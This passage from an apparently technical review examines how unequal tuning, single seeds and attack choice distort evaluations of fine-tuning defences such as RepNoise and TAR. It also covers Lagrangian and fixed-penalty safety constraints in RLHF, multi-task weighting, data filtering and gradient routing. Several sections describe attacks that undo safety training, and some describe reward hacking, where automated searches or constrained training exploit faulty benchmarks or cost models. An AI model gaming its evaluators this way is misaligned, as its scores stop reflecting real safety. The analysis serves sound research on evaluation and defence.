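Rosati and colleagues describe a much wider search for RepNoise than for some of its rivals. They ran Vaccine, another defence, with two values of its main setting. For Security Vectors, they used the learning rate its developers suggested and omitted part of the procedure because the original paper lacked details. RepNoise's lead over these methods may therefore reflect extra tuning as well as a better design.

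*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) later compared RepNoise with its own defence, BECON. BECON adds three weighted terms to an ordinary safety loss. It reduces the slope of the harmful loss around the released model, so that an attacker's early training steps achieve little, and also changes that loss's curvature. Nguyen and colleagues ran RepNoise with the two coefficients from the original RepNoise paper.

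Those coefficients may not have suited the new set-up. When Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to other models, they searched 30 combinations of β and learning rate for each one. The best β for the Qwen models was 250 times the value for Llama-2-7B-chat, and the best learning rate was 50 times as high. Diamant and colleagues found that RMU also needed very different coefficients on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. A competing method's poor result in a comparison paper is therefore weak evidence against it unless someone has tuned it for the model in question.

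Methods being compared sometimes differ in more than tuning. In their test of refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B but used a RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B. Attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 74.5% against RepNoise. Some of that gap could come from the difference in underlying models.

Tuning is less likely to explain TAR's advantage on hazardous knowledge. After an attack, TAR's average accuracy on hazardous biology questions was 35.2% with a weight of 4 on the attack-resistance term and 39.9% with a weight of 1. The four rival methods all ended between 61.3% and 66.0%, more than 20 points above TAR with either weight. The weight mattered more for general knowledge, where TAR's accuracy was 62.5% with a weight of 1 and 54.7% with a weight of 4. Better tuning of the rivals might narrow TAR's lead on hazardous biology, but it would have to make a very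 large difference to close it.

Research on domain generalisation shows how unequal tuning can mislead. The field aims to train models that still work on data from a new source, such as photographs from a different camera. Researchers had proposed many extra loss terms, each apparently better than ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a test suite that gave every method the same search budget and the same rules for choosing settings. No specialised method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about a point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete unless its developers specify how to choose its settings without seeing the test data.

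DomainBed shows that the papers in a field can report steady progress that mostly disappears when every method gets the same tuning budget. It covered only image classification, so it doesn't show that safety penalties are equally ineffective.

### Reporting one seed

Rosati and colleagues used seed 42 for all experiments unless they stated otherwise. They write that they chose it at random and did not optimise it. But they chose RepNoise's other settings because they worked with this seed, so the configuration and the seed were still selected together.

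They report results for two more seeds in an appendix. The table shows harmfulness after three attacks of increasing strength, each of which raises an undefended model's harmfulness to 0.73 or 0.74.

| Attack | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, middle learning rate | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 examples, highest learning rate | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 examples, highest learning rate | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

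The two new seeds give a fresh test of the chosen settings. RepNoise averages 0.76 with these seeds against the strongest attack, no better than having no defence, whereas it scores 0.11 with seed 42. It works with every seed against the weakest attack in the table. Qi and colleagues report that the original attack code had no randomness, so the differences between seeds probably come from training the defence.

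Such results don't fit a normal distribution well, because RepNoise either withstands an attack or collapses. If every configuration had a one-in-three chance of withstanding the strongest attack, a researcher who tried nine configurations once each would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that did (1 − (2/3)⁹ ≈ 0.97). That configuration would still have only a one-in-three chance of withstanding the attack with a new seed.

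In the main comparison, a statistical test favours RepNoise (p < 0.001), but the test uses scores from a single training run, so it can't measure how much results vary between runs.

Nguyen and colleagues independently found the same instability. They first compared RepNoise and BECON with one seed, then repeated two of the attack settings with three seeds. The scores are the percentage of answers that a classifier flagged as harmful.

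| Attack setting and method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More passes over the data, RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 ± 14.8 |
| More passes over the data, BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 ± 1.7 |
| Higher learning rate, RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 ± 20.1 |
| Higher learning rate, BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 ± 0.8 |

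With the first seed, RepNoise led BECON by 12 and 25 points in the two settings. Averaged over three seeds, BECON leads by 6.8 points in the first setting and the two methods are level in the second. The standard error of that 6.8-point difference is about 8.6, so the lead could easily be luck, and the repeats do not establish that BECON is better. BECON's clear advantage is that its results hardly change with the seed.

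Nguyen and colleagues reran only settings in which their own method, BECON, had lost. They did not rerun the settings BECON had won, or two others in which RepNoise had led by smaller margins. If luck contributed to the losses they reran, repeating those settings should on average improve BECON's position. A more even-handed check would repeat the whole comparison or a random part of it.

### Luck on the attacker's side

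Attack results can vary between runs even when the defended model stays the same. Qi and colleagues repeated the original attacks on the released RepNoise model five times, shuffling the attack data differently each time. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made RepNoise about as harmful as the undefended model. The scores Rosati and colleagues originally published fell within the range of the new results, but were neither typical nor the worst case.

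A second implementation of the same attacks succeeded more consistently. The original attack code computed its loss over the prompt and the padding, the filler that makes texts equally long, while the new code computed it only over the answers. The defence may therefore have looked stronger partly because the original attack was weak.

TAR's results also changed when Qi and colleagues repeated three of the attacks on it, running each five times. Tamirisa and colleagues had originally reported that two of these attacks left accuracy on hazardous biology questions near the level of guessing, while the third raised it to about 45%. In the repeated tests, the best run of each attack recovered more than 60% accuracy, close to the original model's score of about 70%.

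Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that TAR's resistance varies in attacks of 1,000 training steps. After correcting the seed fault, they found consistent resistance for the first 500 steps across different data orders. Their updated results use 500-step attacks by default and are averaged over three seeds. TAR still outperforms competing methods in those results, but they now claim resistance to hundreds of steps, whereas they originally claimed up to 5,000.

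Reporting only a defence's best run exaggerates its quality, but even a fair average can mislead when the defence faces deliberate attackers, because an attacker can repeat a failed attack with a new seed and keep the best result. If an attack works one time in five, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the defence's worst result over several seeds.

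The same problem arises when researchers average over different attacks. TAR's original evaluation used 28 attacks, 20 of which applied the same approach to the same dataset with different settings. One type of fine-tuning largely broke the safeguard, but only 2 of the 28 attacks used it. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 70%, the average would be about 28%. An attacker who knew about the two successful attacks would have no reason to try the others.

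### Rankings that change with the attack

Even when researchers do no tuning, the choice of attack settings can determine which method wins. Nguyen and colleagues compared RepNoise and BECON at six attack learning rates, using one seed. As the rate increased, the lead switched between the two methods four times. RepNoise's largest lead, 25 points at the third rate, vanished in the three-seed rerun.

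They then added more defences, including Booster, which also limits how quickly harmful fine-tuning can reduce its loss. Booster had a lower harmful score than BECON in five of the six tests that varied the number of passes over the data, but a higher score in five of the six that varied the learning rate. Either method could therefore look like the better defence if a paper reported only one of these sweeps.

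The ranking of methods also depends on the summary statistic. Nguyen and colleagues point out that BECON is the only one of five methods to rank in the top three in every test. But across the eleven distinct settings (one appears in both sweeps), RepNoise came first in four, BECON and Booster in three each, and Vaccine in one. Two of RepNoise's first places are the ones that disappeared over three seeds. Neither summary is dishonest, but a researcher who can choose between them after seeing the results has another way to influence which method looks best.

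### Where the bias is shown and where it is only suspected

RepNoise is the clearest case of selection bias. The seed used in the search gave far better results than fresh seeds, and Nguyen et al. and Qi et al. also found large variation in their experiments. TAR is a clear case of leakage between training and testing, but much of its advantage remained after the correction.

For many other methods, researchers have reported only one run per coefficient, which makes bias possible but doesn't demonstrate it. In Zhu and colleagues' sweep of the safety-direction penalty on their smaller model, for example, the rate of harmful answers across the six positive values of λ averages 11.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. If λ made no difference among those values, the best of the six should still be about 4.7 points below the average by chance. The actual best is 3.7 points below it.

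The sweep therefore gives no good reason to prefer λ = 0.01, even though it had the lowest rate. But the 10.0% rate in the researchers' main comparison is close to the sweep's average, so their choice of λ probably introduced little bias.

Small leads are less trustworthy than large ones. On a school maths task, Nguyen and colleagues report a harmful score of 8.92% for a simplified version of BECON and 9.06% for Booster. They give 10.40% elsewhere in the paper for what appears to be the same version of BECON. The 0.14-point lead over Booster is much smaller than the 1.48-point difference between the two BECON scores.

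By contrast, luck can't plausibly explain BECON's improvement over ordinary safety training when a customer's data contains some harmful examples. On Qwen2-7B, the curvature terms alone reduced harmful scores by 10.9 to 26.6 points, while the standard deviation over three seeds was at most 1.5 points.

### What happens when a program searches for the loss

AI systems can now propose new loss functions, run the experiments and use the results to design the next attempt. They can test far more ideas than a human team, which increases both the chance of a real discovery and the size of the selection bias. The bias grows slowly, however, rising from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations when the number of equally good candidates increases from 100 to 10,000.

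A greater danger is that the search exploits a fault in the test. TAR's training accidentally benefited from a fixed set of data orders. A program that keeps modifying a loss to raise its score could exploit a similar fault, or duplicated test questions, or a classifier that labels nonsense as safe. This is a form of reward hacking in which the benchmark is the proxy reward.

Defences against fine-tuning carry a realistic risk that the model will produce nonsense when attacked. Rosati and colleagues note that very low harmfulness scores often came from models whose output had broken down during the attack. One such model answered a question about stealing corn with garbled sentences about corn. A developer may be content for an attacked model to become useless, but a search based only on the harmfulness score can't distinguish garbled output from a coherent refusal.

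Correcting the inflated score takes few extra runs. Suppose a program tests 1,000 losses once each. Running the top-scoring loss five more times, with new seeds and new test questions, adds 0.5% to the number of runs. If the researchers report only the average of the new runs, they give an unbiased estimate of that loss's quality. If single runs have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average has a standard error of 6.7 points.

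The estimate from the final test stays unbiased only if researchers don't use it to guide the search. If the winner fails and they resume the search until another candidate passes, the final test becomes part of the selection. The best of ten equally good finalists would again look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is.

### How to make comparisons fairer

Each method in a comparison should get the same number of tuning runs, counting runs that fail. A method with three coefficients may need more runs than a method with one, and it is fair for the comparison to reflect this disadvantage. Researchers can also report each method's best validated result after 5, 10 and 20 runs, so that a developer with little computing time can see which method to choose.

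Researchers should tune the weights on different attacks from the ones in their final results, as Zou and colleagues did with separate validation attacks. For defences against fine-tuning, using the same attack with a different learning rate is only a weak separation. Holding back an entire type of attack and an entire dataset is a harder test. Nguyen and colleagues took a step in this direction by using separate sets of harmful examples to train the defence, attack it and measure the outcome.

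Publishing the full sweep shows whether a good result depends on one precise setting. Most of the settings near RepNoise's successful one failed, which should worry any developer who plans to use it on a new model. A sweep also lets readers estimate the selection bias, as in the safety-direction penalty example.

The number of seeds should depend on how much the results vary. If two methods both have a standard deviation of 15 points, each needs about 18 seeds for a 10-point difference to be twice its standard error. Three seeds are plenty to detect a difference that large for a method as stable as BECON. Three were also enough to expose RepNoise's instability, though they are too few to measure its average precisely.

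Computing costs don't justify skipping these repeats, at least for models of this size. Rosati and colleagues estimate that one RepNoise training run takes just under two hours on four graphics processors and costs about 2.80 Canadian dollars. Ten more seeds would have cost about 28 dollars, plus at most 14 dollars to repeat the strongest attack on each resulting model.

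## Can automatic weights or hard constraints remove the tuning?

Automatic methods can remove most of the search for a coefficient when a developer can state a limit and measure whether the model meets it. The developer still has to choose the limit, and the result is only as good as the measurement. Methods that balance losses without a limit have mostly done no better than well-tuned fixed weights.

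### Letting the limit set the weight

The Lagrangian method starts from a constraint, L_aux ≤ ε, and learns the coefficient λ during training. In this setting λ is called the multiplier. At each step, the program measures L_aux and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(L_aux − ε))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier λ rises while the model breaks the limit and falls when there is slack, but never below zero. The program then takes an ordinary gradient step on L_main + λ·L_aux.

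This example reuses the one-parameter problem, with L_main = (θ − 4)², L_aux = θ² and a limit of 1. Training starts at θ = 2 and λ = 2, with η = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1 for θ.

| Step | L_aux | New λ | Combined gradient | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 | −4 + 14 = 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.5 + 0 = 3.5 | −6 + 7 = 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 3.5 − 0.095 = 3.405 | −6.2 + 6.129 = −0.071 | 0.907 |

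With further steps, θ settles at 1 and λ at 3, the coefficient that meets the limit exactly. If the main loss changes to (θ − 8)², the same settings lead to λ = 7, and θ still ends at 1.

### A much wider working range

Ramirez and colleagues tried this method on the classifier that had to put at least 70% of points in one group, where only one of twenty fixed coefficients had come close. They reused those twenty numbers as values of η. With each of the fifteen values from about 0.002 to 100, the classifier put 70% of the points in that group, to within 0.25 percentage points, and reached the best possible accuracy of about 80%.

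The smaller values failed because the multiplier grew too slowly. With η = 0.001 and a shortfall of 20 percentage points, λ gains at most 0.0002 per step, or 2 over the 10,000-step run. That run reached only 60%. Longer training would probably have solved this problem, but it can't correct a badly chosen fixed coefficient.

The Lagrangian method also benefited from better measurement. A count of points changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so both the Lagrangian method and the fixed penalty adjusted the classifier using a smooth estimate of the count. The Lagrangian method could still use the true count to adjust its multiplier, which a fixed penalty can't do. Ramirez and colleagues note that a Lagrangian method using only the smooth estimate would not have met the real limit.

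The method added about 5% to the training time here and under 2% in the experiment on network sparsity. Searching for a fixed coefficient in that experiment took seven full runs.

### When the multiplier keeps swinging

A plain Lagrangian can fail when the Pareto front bulges away from the origin, as in the cosine problem. The correct solution, x = π/6 ≈ 0.524 with a multiplier of 0.577, is a maximum of the weighted sum. At x = 0.6, slightly over the limit, the gradient is −0.565 + 0.577 × 0.825 ≈ −0.09, so gradient descent moves x further from the solution. The multiplier grows until x falls back under the limit. By then the multiplier is too large, so x keeps falling until the multiplier has come down, and the cycle repeats.

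Degrave and Korshunova show these oscillations in a follow-up post, *How we can make machine learning algorithms tunable* (2021). They warn that the method can still look good in a paper because researchers can stop the run at a favourable moment, which is another source of selection bias.

Their preferred remedy is the modified differential method of multipliers, which John Platt and Alan Barr introduced to machine learning in 1988. It adds damping by replacing λ in the gradient step with

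λ + c·(L_aux − ε)

where c is the damping strength. The multiplier reflects past violations, but the new term responds immediately to the current one. At x = 0.6 with c = 10, the weight rises from 0.577 to 1.22 and the gradient becomes +0.45, which moves x back towards the answer. Below the limit, the new term is negative and relieves the pressure before λ has had time to fall.

Damping can also turn a local maximum of the weighted sum into a local minimum. At x = π/6, the second derivative of the weighted sum is −1.155 and damping adds 0.75c, so the point becomes a minimum once c exceeds about 1.54. Ramirez and colleagues used an equivalent method on the cosine problem and found the right answer at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

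Degrave and Korshunova point out that c affects how fast training converges but not which solution it finds. A poor choice of c therefore does less harm than a poor choice of λ. But c has to be large enough, and in general the theory guarantees convergence only from a starting point near the solution.

They also describe a simpler method with no multiplier. It follows only the auxiliary gradient until the model meets the limit, then only the main gradient until the model breaks it again. This works on fronts of either shape, but each phase can undo the other's progress. It also works poorly with small batches, because the model can break the limit on one batch by chance while meeting it on the full dataset.

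### Steering the KL penalty towards a target

Developers of language models have adjusted weights automatically since at least 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed that runs with the same KL coefficient β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference model. To make runs comparable, they chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

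e = (KL − target) / target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β·(1 + 0.1·e)

Suppose the target is 8 nats and the current divergence is 12. The relative error is 0.5, which the cut-off reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes 35 updates to double. A target, unlike a limit, works in both directions, so the controller weakens the penalty whenever the divergence is below the target.

Because β changes slowly, its starting value still matters. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive controller but still searched for a starting coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers discarded runs that ended with a divergence above 20 because they associated such high values with repetitive reward hacking. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), an adaptive run that started at β = 0.05 drifted so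 far that the growing KL term eventually dominated, and the reward began to fall midway through training.

Tuning by hand remained an option. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, compared KL coefficients using human ratings. Both 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

A controller can hold the divergence near a target, but developers still need fresh human judgments to find the best target.

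### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used a Lagrangian to limit how harmful a language model's responses are. Human raters judged helpfulness and harm separately. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments. The cost model gives positive scores to harmful responses and negative scores to safe ones.

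Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. A set of responses can meet that limit even if one of them is seriously harmful. If nine responses each have a cost of −5 and a tenth has a cost of +15, the average is −3, which meets the strictest limit they used.

They updated the logarithm of the multiplier:

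ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − limit)

This keeps λ above zero. Degrave and Korshunova advise against such forms because λ should reach exactly zero when the cost is below the limit. A small λ also recovers slowly. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 3 above the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.13, but from 0.1 to only 0.1012.

Three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, cut the share of harmful responses from 53.1% to 2.5%, according to human labels. Helpfulness ratings also rose. But the multiplier accounts for only part of these gains, because each round also used new preference data and new reward and cost models, and the last two added prompts that researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers.

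A more direct test of the multiplier compares it with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4's judgments still favoured the adaptive method. Only two of the seven weights were in the useful range, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap.

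Safe RLHF also has settings of its own, and Dai and colleagues changed several of them between rounds.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL coefficient | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on a loss that preserves earlier training | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The first three settings replace a single fixed weight, and the last two are ordinary coefficients that the method leaves in place.

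Later work adapts this approach. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same logarithmic update to models that also process images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes methods that replace the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs. Its own method balances reward against cost during text generation, without changing the model's weights.

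### A fixed penalty on violations

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for returning to a fixed coefficient. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

average reward − λ·max(0, average cost − limit)

A violation penalty differs from an ordinary weighted sum because it applies only when the model breaks the limit. In the one-parameter example, the weighted sum (θ − 4)² + 30θ² has its minimum at about θ = 0.13, far below the limit of 1. The violation penalty (θ − 4)² + 30·max(0, θ² − 1) has its minimum at exactly θ = 1, and any λ of at least 3 gives the same result. A developer needs a λ that is large enough, which is easier to find than an exact value. In the cosine problem, the violation penalty also has its minimum at the right answer for any λ above 1.73. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt such penalties from their criticism.

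Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under their objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy that obeys the limit. They also prove that this policy exceeds the limit by at most δ if λ ≥ R/δ, where R is the largest possible reward. They assume that rewards are never negative. If rewards range from −R to R, the required λ doubles.

This guarantee is weaker than the word "certifiable" suggests. If R = 10, a λ of 30 allows the average cost to exceed the limit by 0.33, which is a lot for a cost that runs from 0 to 1. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. The guarantee limits only the average score from a cost model, so individual responses can still be harmful.

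Pandit and colleagues compared a fixed λ of 30 with a λ that changed between 3 and 10. With the changing λ, many responses to jailbreak prompts stayed above the cost limit. With λ = 30, every tested response fell within the limit, but many became much less helpful, including some that would have been safe anyway.

The comparison can't show whether a fixed weight beats a changing one, because the fixed weight was also at least three times as large. Runs with a fixed λ of 10, or with a multiplier allowed to rise to 30, would separate the two effects. The loss of helpfulness is also surprising, since the penalty should disappear once the average cost is below the limit. It may occur because training estimates the average from small batches, so some batches exceed the limit by chance and a weight of 30 then overwhelms the reward.

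A second experiment varied the cost model and the training objective separately. Human evaluators judged the responses.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Violation penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Violation penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the objective raised the share of safe responses by 6 percentage points, and changing only the cost model raised it by 11. Changing both raised it by 30, so the violation penalty helped much more when the cost model was better. The prompts came from the same curated collection as the new cost model's training data, which probably favours CS-RLHF. In a separate human comparison on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF had a smaller advantage over Safe RLHF, with win rates of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness.

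The two papers report different accuracies for the original cost model. Pandit and colleagues tested it on 1,000 labelled responses and found that it wrongly flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an overall accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues reported accuracies between 85% and 96% for their cost models. Pandit and colleagues may have used a different version of the model or a different threshold.

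Their explanation for the errors is also doubtful. The original cost model learns from safety labels and from comparisons between pairs of responses. They argue that the comparisons outnumber the labels and can push a safe response into the unsafe range. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both responses' safety labels in every comparison. If raters rank a safe response as more harmful than one with a score of −0.9, minimising that loss gives the safe response a score of −0.45, which is still in the safe range.

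Pandit and colleagues still had to tune their fixed penalty. They chose λ by trying several values, and they acknowledge that the right value depends on the task.

### Balancing losses without a limit

Research on multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, has produced many ways to set weights automatically. Most try to treat the tasks evenly and do not take a limit as input.

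Kendall and colleagues' uncertainty weighting learns a number σ for each task and minimises the sum of L/(2σ²) + log σ. For a given loss L, the best choice is σ² = L, so the task's weight becomes 1/(2L). This solves the problem of units, because rescaling the loss divides its weight by the same factor. For a safety requirement, however, the weight moves in the wrong direction. It halves when the safety loss doubles, whereas a Lagrangian multiplier would rise.

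GradNorm adjusts the loss weights so that the tasks' gradients have similar sizes and the tasks learn at similar rates. It has its own setting, α, which controls how strongly it evens out those rates. Gradient surgery, or PCGrad, applies gradient projection to any task's gradient that conflicts with another's.

Two studies in 2022 found that these methods had little advantage over simple sums. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained networks to translate English into both French and Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same average effect as changing the loss weights. GradNorm, PCGrad and the other automatic methods all ended on the trade-off curve traced by these fixed mixtures, not beyond it. In most runs, the automatic weights barely changed.

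When Romanian replaced Chinese, the best fixed mixture did better on both languages than every automatic method. There was much less Romanian data, and the automatic methods set nearly equal weights, which led to worse results on new text.

Xin and colleagues also found that computing a separate gradient for each task cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Spending the same time on a larger model with fixed weights improved both translations. But fixed weights also took a lot of compute, since tracing each front required 54 training runs.

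Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, gave every task's loss a weight of 1. With standard precautions against overfitting, such as stopping training early, this plain sum matched or beat specialised multi-task methods on image and robot-control tasks. They suggest that the specialised methods helped in earlier papers mainly by reducing overfitting, which simpler techniques can also do.

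Both studies attribute many of the reported gains to poorly tuned baselines. Xin and colleagues found that when they tested only three widely spaced learning rates, shifting those three values changed the best score 6 to 7 times as much as changing the seed did. Repeating a run with new seeds can therefore miss the main source of uncertainty in a comparison.

A later, broader test supports simple sums but not equal weights. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023), tested networks of different sizes on several image datasets. The best weights were rarely equal, even when the goal was the unweighted average of the task scores. Tuning mattered most when the tasks were very uneven, as they often are when a small safety dataset accompanies a large task dataset.

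Royer and colleagues also found that the ranking of different weights was often similar for small and large networks of the same type, so developers can save compute by tuning on a small one first. For problems with many tasks, they used population-based training, which trains several networks at once and repeatedly replaces the weaker ones with modified copies of the stronger ones.

These results don't rule out an advantage for automatic methods in unusual cases. Hu and colleagues found that only automatic methods reached some balanced outcomes, but their network had a single hidden unit. Xin and colleagues found no such gap in the larger networks they trained.

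### What developers still have to choose

A limit is easier to choose than a coefficient because it has a meaning outside the training run. "At most half the units active" means the same thing for any network. A limit on a learned cost score is harder to interpret. Dai and colleagues changed theirs from 0 to −3, and it is impossible to tell from that value alone how many harmful responses it permits. If a limit can't be met, the multiplier keeps rising until the penalty outweighs the main objective.

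The choice of step size matters less than the choice of a fixed coefficient, at least in the small classification test. In reinforcement learning, the measurements are noisy and the model changes while the multiplier is still adjusting, so the range of safe step sizes may be narrower. Developers could check this by repeating a run with step sizes ten times smaller and ten times larger.

A model that meets a limit during training may still exceed it on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it may stay below the limit on average for familiar prompts but exceed it on new jailbreaks.

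The most serious problem is that a constraint can limit the wrong quantity. The teacher model that Cohen and colleagues trained, for example, stayed within a hard KL limit by learning to say nothing. A constraint based on a cost model can fail in a similar way. As the multiplier rises, training pushes the model harder toward responses that the cost model scores as safe, including harmful ones scored wrongly. New human labels can reveal this reward hacking, but the multiplier can't, because it is adjusted using only the cost model's scores.

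## Are designs with one driving objective more reliable?

Some single-objective designs are more reliable for some purposes. For example, filtering dangerous text out of the pretraining data protects a model against later fine-tuning attacks much better than existing post-training defences do. Most other single-objective designs replace a loss coefficient with another setting that can matter just as much, such as the wording of a prompt or the strength of an added vector.

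### The argument for a single objective

In a single-objective design, one loss supplies the gradient and the safety requirement enters by another route. The argument for such designs has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every coefficient adds a dimension to the search for good settings.
2. When the main objective is strong and a penalty is weak, training tends to find a way around the penalty.
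3. A requirement built into the data, the architecture or the forward pass should therefore hold more steadily.

Having fewer loss coefficients leaves fewer combinations to search, but dropping them shrinks the overall search only if the new design adds fewer settings than it removes.

Some evidence also suggests that training gets around penalties. When Zhu and colleagues penalised drift in some layers, it sometimes grew in the next ones. But training can get around built-in requirements too. The teacher model that learned to say nothing had a hard KL limit built into its network instead of a penalty that could be outweighed.

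### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

The best evidence for the conclusion comes from data filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from ever learning facts relevant to biological weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered text. Their filter flags any document containing at least two terms from a list that a language model compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. A small classifier can then review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones.

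In the main part of training, filtering removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the total. In a shorter final stage, a strong filter again removed everything flagged (9.4%), while a weak filter used the classifier and removed 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated knowledge.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, over ten times as much as the post-training defences could. One of those defences was circuit breaking, Zou and colleagues' method of turning harmful activations at a right angle to their original direction. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. A post-training defence probably leaves most of the knowledge in the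 weights, whereas an attacker has to teach it to a filtered model from scratch.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run more. They think good training data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing time.

Filtering can't stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a paper's abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this. The strongest defence across attacks in the study combined filtering with circuit breaking, which uses a two-term loss. But no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

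Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which removing toxic or other harmful text sometimes left models less resistant to certain attacks. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If so, a developer can't produce reliable refusals just by deleting bad examples.

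### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A filter depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Gradient routing is an alternative when labels are incomplete. The model trains on all the data, but hazardous examples update only a chosen part of the network, which the developer later deletes.

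Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by replacing a layer's output a with

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The output is a for every value of the mask m. With m = 1 the gradient flows normally, and with m = 0 it stops, so m controls where the model learns without changing its prediction.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories about trees and forests. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers, routed words typical of those stories to the new neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed more of that learning than filtering out the labelled stories did. They think the likely reason is an effect they call absorption, in which the new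 neurons, once they specialise in forests, also take up most of the learning from unlabelled forest stories. However, the model also performed worse on other stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed.

Gradient routing does not always eliminate extra terms. The mask on the original neurons was −0.75 for the words most specific to forest stories. A negative mask reverses the gradient, so the method includes a form of gradient ascent with a weight of 0.75. The loss also had an L1 penalty, although a control run without routing showed that it had no measurable effect.

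In another experiment, the extra loss terms were essential. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and tried to store 0–4 in one half of its internal code and 5–9 in the other. They added an L1 penalty (weight 0.003) and a penalty on correlations between the halves (weight 0.1). The table shows a separate decoder's average error over 20 runs when it reconstructed each group of digits from the half meant for 5–9. If the split worked, the error should be high for 0–4 and low for 5–9.

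| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing and L1 penalty | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Both penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| L1 penalty, no routing, trained on 5–9 only | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Neither routing alone nor the penalties alone split the digits. Ordinary training on half the digits with an L1 penalty worked almost as well as routing with an L1 penalty. Cloud and colleagues think separating digits is unnatural for this network and therefore needs heavy regularisation. They also acknowledge that gradient routing is sensitive to which data they route, where they route it and the mask weights.

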